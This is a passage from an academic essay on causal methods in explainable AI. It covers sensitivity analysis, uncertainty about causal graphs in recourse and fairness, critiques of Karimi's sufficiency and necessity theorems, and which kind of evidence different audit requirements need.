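Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose some unrecorded condition raises the probability of disease by *e*, whichever scanner staff use, and the share of patients who have it is higher by *g* among those with portable scans. The condition alone would produce a gap of *e* × *g* between the two disease rates. The hospital's gap is 0.48, so a condition with *e* = 0.6 would need *g* = 0.8 to explain all of it, and severity has exactly these values. If doctors could rule out any product above 0.2, at least 0.28 of the gap would have to come from the scanner, but they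 can't use this calculation to justify that limit.

A third option is to report the answer under each plausible graph. Valério and colleagues (2026) do this for fairness audits in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. They run causal discovery on repeated random samples of the records, calculate the fairness measures under the resulting graphs, and report how much the results vary. They contrast this with earlier work that fixes the graph and varies the strength of hidden confounding. Their method assumes there are no hidden variables, so neither approach gives a wide enough range for an auditor who is unsure about both the graph and hidden confounding.

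### Advice that passes the checks and fails

Li and colleagues tested how to give advice when several causal graphs are possible. For each candidate graph, they fitted equations to 128 simulated records using Gaussian processes, which fit flexible curves and estimate the uncertainty of the fit. They searched for the least demanding action that worked under every candidate graph, and also ran a relaxed search that required success under only 80% of them. Because the data were simulated, they could check each action against the true model.

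With three features and straight-line relations, the strict search found an action for about 91% of people, and about 99% of those actions worked. The results were much worse for 1,000 people described by chains of 20 features:

| The action has to work under | People offered an action | Actions that worked under the true model |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 candidate graphs | 341 | 251 |
| At least 16 of the 20 | 436 | 184 |

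The relaxed search advised 95 more people but helped 67 fewer. It allows an action to fail under four graphs, and the true graph can be one of them. All 436 actions passed a fresh check against the fitted models, yet only 42% worked. Therefore, if 80% of the causal models support an applicant's plan, that doesn't necessarily mean it has an 80% chance of success. Li and colleagues also warn that this share isn't a calibrated probability, and recommend telling people which graphs an action fails under.

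The strict search can leave people without any advice. In a simulated loan study with eight candidate graphs, where applicants couldn't change their savings directly, the strict search found an action for only 19 of 1,000 applicants. Requiring success under only four of the eight graphs raised this to 202. Sometimes no safe plan exists. For example, if the lender looked only at debt and the applicant could change only her savings, no plan would work under both models.

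Knowing the correct causal graph does not guarantee that recommended actions will work. In one test, researchers supplied the correct graph for features with curved relations. Actions based on straight-line equations worked 64.8% of the time, compared with 99.4% for actions based on flexible curves, although the flexible method offered an action to fewer people.

These results all assume that the candidate graphs include the true one and that there are no hidden confounders. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) assumes even more. It models how advice changes both people's features and the outcome the lender wants to predict, but it takes the causal model as known and leaves uncertainty about the graph for future work.

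A wrong graph can also distort feature attributions. *Causal SHAP* (2025) scales each feature's credit by its total causal effect on the target in a graph learned from data. A feature with no path to the target in that graph gets zero credit, even if the discovery program missed a real path and the model uses the feature.

Sometimes the result depends on what the user assumes about the source of correlations between features. Heskes and colleagues prove that if all features share one place in the causal order, their method gives the same values as one of two older rules. It matches intervention on the model's inputs if the user attributes every correlation to confounding, and the conditional rule if she assumes that the features influence one another. Under the conditional rule, a feature that the model ignores can get credit.

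*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) compares world-level causal attributions with both of these rules on an artificial graph that includes a hidden confounder. The results differed significantly, and the paper concludes that causal attributions are more reliable. But the comparison assumed a known graph, so it shows the harm of ignoring causes but not of getting them wrong.

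### Karimi's two theorems

Amir-Hossein Karimi co-wrote the study of competing graphs with Li, so he knows how hard causal models are to find. In his position paper of March 2026, he nevertheless argues that explainable AI can't do without them. He reduces the field to six questions:

1. What explains how the data are distributed?
2. Which underlying factors produce the data?
3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
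4. How do the model's internal mechanisms work?
5. Why did the model make this decision for this input?
6. Why would a different input have led to a different decision?

The questions are assigned in order, two to each of Pearl's three levels. An answer is "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches the one given by the true structural causal model.

His sufficiency theorem states that anyone with full access to the true model can answer all six questions if the model has no causal loops or unmeasured confounders and its outside influences are well defined. This is unsurprising, because such a model determines every association, intervention and counterfactual among its variables.

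The necessity theorem states that a model with even one wrong equation, or the wrong distribution of outside influences, must answer at least one of the six questions incorrectly. It relies on the assumption that the questions are "separating", meaning that any two different models give different answers to at least one of them. The proof then needs only three steps:

1. Take any model that differs from the true one.
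2. By assumption, the two models give different answers to at least one question.
3. By definition, the true model's answer is correct, so the other model's answer is wrong.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption, which can fail. For example, *Y* = *X* + *U* and *Y* = *X* − *U* are different equations, but they give the same answers about *X* and *Y* at all three levels when *U* follows a bell curve centred on zero. Karimi defends the assumption for graphs in the same equivalence class on the grounds that an intervention can reveal which way an arrow points. That defence doesn't cover two models with the same graph, such as these.

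Even where the assumption holds, the theorem implies little about any one requirement. A wrong model must get at least one question wrong, but it may get the other five right. The two models of savings and debt give different predictions of what happens if the applicant saves more, but under either model the lender's rule compares savings with debts and ignores race, which anyone can confirm by reading the rule.

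The phrase "true model" also has two meanings. Karimi links the first two questions to a causal model of the world and the next two to a causal model of the trained network. When he argues that question 3 requires causal information, he considers someone who can only estimate the relation between inputs and outputs from past records, where a hidden variable could mislead her. An engineer who can run the network doesn't have this problem.

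Karimi responds to the criticism that his theorems are tautological by saying that they define an ideal. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the most accurate classifier theoretically possible, which researchers approach but rarely reach. He argues that defining the ideal gives the field a way to measure progress.

An unattainable ideal can be useful, but the true causal model is harder to use as one than a perfect classifier. Researchers can measure how often a classifier errs on new records. But a lender can't learn from new records, however many it collects, whether savings affect debt or debt affects savings, so it needs an experiment to measure how far its model is from the true causal model.

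Karimi also concedes that correlational explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, because the causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its purpose. He still prefers even approximate causal models for high-stakes decisions, because a change in circumstances typically alters one mechanism and leaves the rest alone. For example, if the hospital changes its scanning policy, severity will affect the disease just as before. This is a good argument for causal knowledge when a requirement must hold under new conditions, but it doesn't apply to a requirement about current approval rates.

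### A trained model as a mathematical object

In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) argues that a model's inputs don't, strictly speaking, cause its outputs. He treats trained models as abstract, mathematical objects because researchers define and analyse them as functions, and because software is a specification that many machines can carry out. The same classifier can run on a phone and on a server, so it isn't identical to the electrical events in either.

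Buijsman takes Woodward's conditions for an intervention, removes the word "cause", and finds that changing a model's input can satisfy them. He can therefore keep the structural equations and what-if questions without interpreting them causally.

Buijsman must explain why inputs explain outputs and not the reverse, even though the equation *y* = 2*x* lets us calculate *x* from *y* as easily as *y* from *x*. Programs that search for counterfactual explanations similarly start from the desired decision and look for an input that produces it. Buijsman answers that any machine running the model must have the input before it can compute the output. He accepts that the direction of explanation therefore still comes from causes in real machines.

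An engineer would run the same experiments whichever view she held. But Buijsman's abstract model and the program on a real machine give the same answers only if there are no bugs or malfunctions. An auditor who certifies a bank's system therefore has to test the running program, because a bug that cuts the last digit off an applicant's income could make it violate a requirement that the abstract model meets.

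His case is stronger for what he calls explanations by constraint. Three common measures of fairness require a model to give two groups the same rate of positive predictions, the same true positive rate and the same true negative rate. Suppose 50% of one group and 20% of another have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases and clears 90% of healthy people in both groups. The shares of people who test positive are

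- first group: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%
- second group: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%

The test satisfies the second and third measures but fails the first. When the disease rates differ, no test can satisfy all three unless it flags sick and healthy people equally often, which would make it useless. If a hospital demands all three, this arithmetic explains why its developers keep failing, and experiments on the model would add nothing to the explanation.

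### Finding a fault without its cause

Palacio and colleagues imagine someone rejecting an unfair model without knowing what makes it unfair. Facial recognition provides a real example. Buijsman recalls that some systems were much less accurate for people with dark skin. Measuring accuracy separately for each group revealed the fault and would have been enough to reject the systems. To fix the fault, developers needed to know a cause, and they found one in the training data, which consisted mainly of light-skinned faces. A more representative dataset significantly reduced the gap in accuracy.

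The example works because this kind of unfairness is a difference between measured rates. If "unfair" instead means that an applicant would have received a different decision had she belonged to another group, finding that the model is unfair requires a causal claim.

Pluralists extend the point to explanations in general. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types and treats none of them as primary:

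- diagnostic explanations, which identify what in the model produced a particular output
- expectation explanations, which describe how the model generally behaves
- explication explanations, which make an output understandable to a particular person
- role explanations, which justify using the model in its social setting

Yao compares the first type to an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder's data may show that an engine failed, but crash investigators also examine the maintenance crew, the pilots' procedures and the regulations. Similarly, a perfect diagnosis of a credit model wouldn't show a regulator whether the bank had the authority to let the model make decisions without human review.

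This pluralism leaves room for causal explanation. Yao adopts Woodward's view of causes and distinguishes the four types of explanation by where people would use each one to intervene: in a trained model, its design, the way it presents results or the rules for its use. Yao and Karimi therefore agree that the kind of explanation needed depends on its purpose. Yao's only objection is that a causal account of the model would not serve every purpose.

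In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez wants to drop the word "explanation". He argues that XAI's explanations bear little resemblance to scientific ones, and that the field's real aim is understanding, which we should judge by how successfully a person uses the system. On his view, a simplified model of a network can help even though it isn't strictly true. That standard suits someone who works with a system every day, but it is too lenient for an audit, because doctors could have used the hospital's scanner model successfully for years without learning that it would fail under a new policy.

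### What evidence does each requirement need?

The type of evidence depends on how exactly someone words the requirement. Sorting some common ones by Pearl's levels, and by whether they concern the model or the world, gives the following:

| Requirement | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lender approves two groups at the same rate | Association | The requirement only compares two rates in the records |
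| A diagnostic model misses the disease equally often in two groups | Association | Comparing predictions with later diagnoses gives both rates |
| The model doesn't read the health entry | Intervention on the model | In past records, health varies together with other entries |
| The background doesn't change a classifier's label | Intervention on the model | Collected photographs rarely show the same animal in two settings |
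| The model stays accurate under a new scanning policy | Intervention in the world | The policy breaks a link that the old records contain |
| Advice works for most applicants of a certain kind | Intervention in the world | Acting on the advice may change several features |
| A typing error didn't decide this application | Counterfactual about the model | The claim concerns one decision that the lender has already made |
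| Advice would have worked for this applicant | Counterfactual about the world | The result depends on her own background factors |
| This driver would pay the same premium if she belonged to another racial group | Counterfactual about the world | Nobody can observe the same driver in both groups |

You can't tell how hard a requirement is to check from its level alone. The typing error involves a counterfactual, but an engineer can check it in seconds by correcting the entry and rerunning the model. The new scanning policy is a level lower, yet the hospital may need a trial to study it.

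Some requirements that look like simple comparisons also depend on a counterfactual. Suppose a rule says that a lender must approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. The lender sees whether applicants repay only if it approved them. To count the creditworthy applicants it refused, it would have to know which of them would have repaid a loan. The diagnostic model avoids this problem only if the hospital eventually diagnoses everyone, including patients the model declared healthy.

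When the evidence for a requirement is unavailable, it may be possible to weaken the requirement. Without the full causal model, nobody can guarantee that advice to an applicant will work, so Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) propose two alternatives in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*. One averages over many possible causal equations. The other makes no assumptions about the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. Because the second approach makes a claim about a group instead of a promise to one person, it needs evidence about interventions rather than counterfactuals. In their tests, both approaches gave more reliable advice than methods that ignored the uncertainty.

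A designer can also meet a counterfactual requirement without calculating any counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) builds on Kusner and colleagues' result that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the protected attribute doesn't influence. An insurer with several candidate graphs could therefore use only the features that race doesn't influence in any of them. It wouldn't need to know which graph was correct, as long as one of them was, but it might have few features left for predicting accidents.
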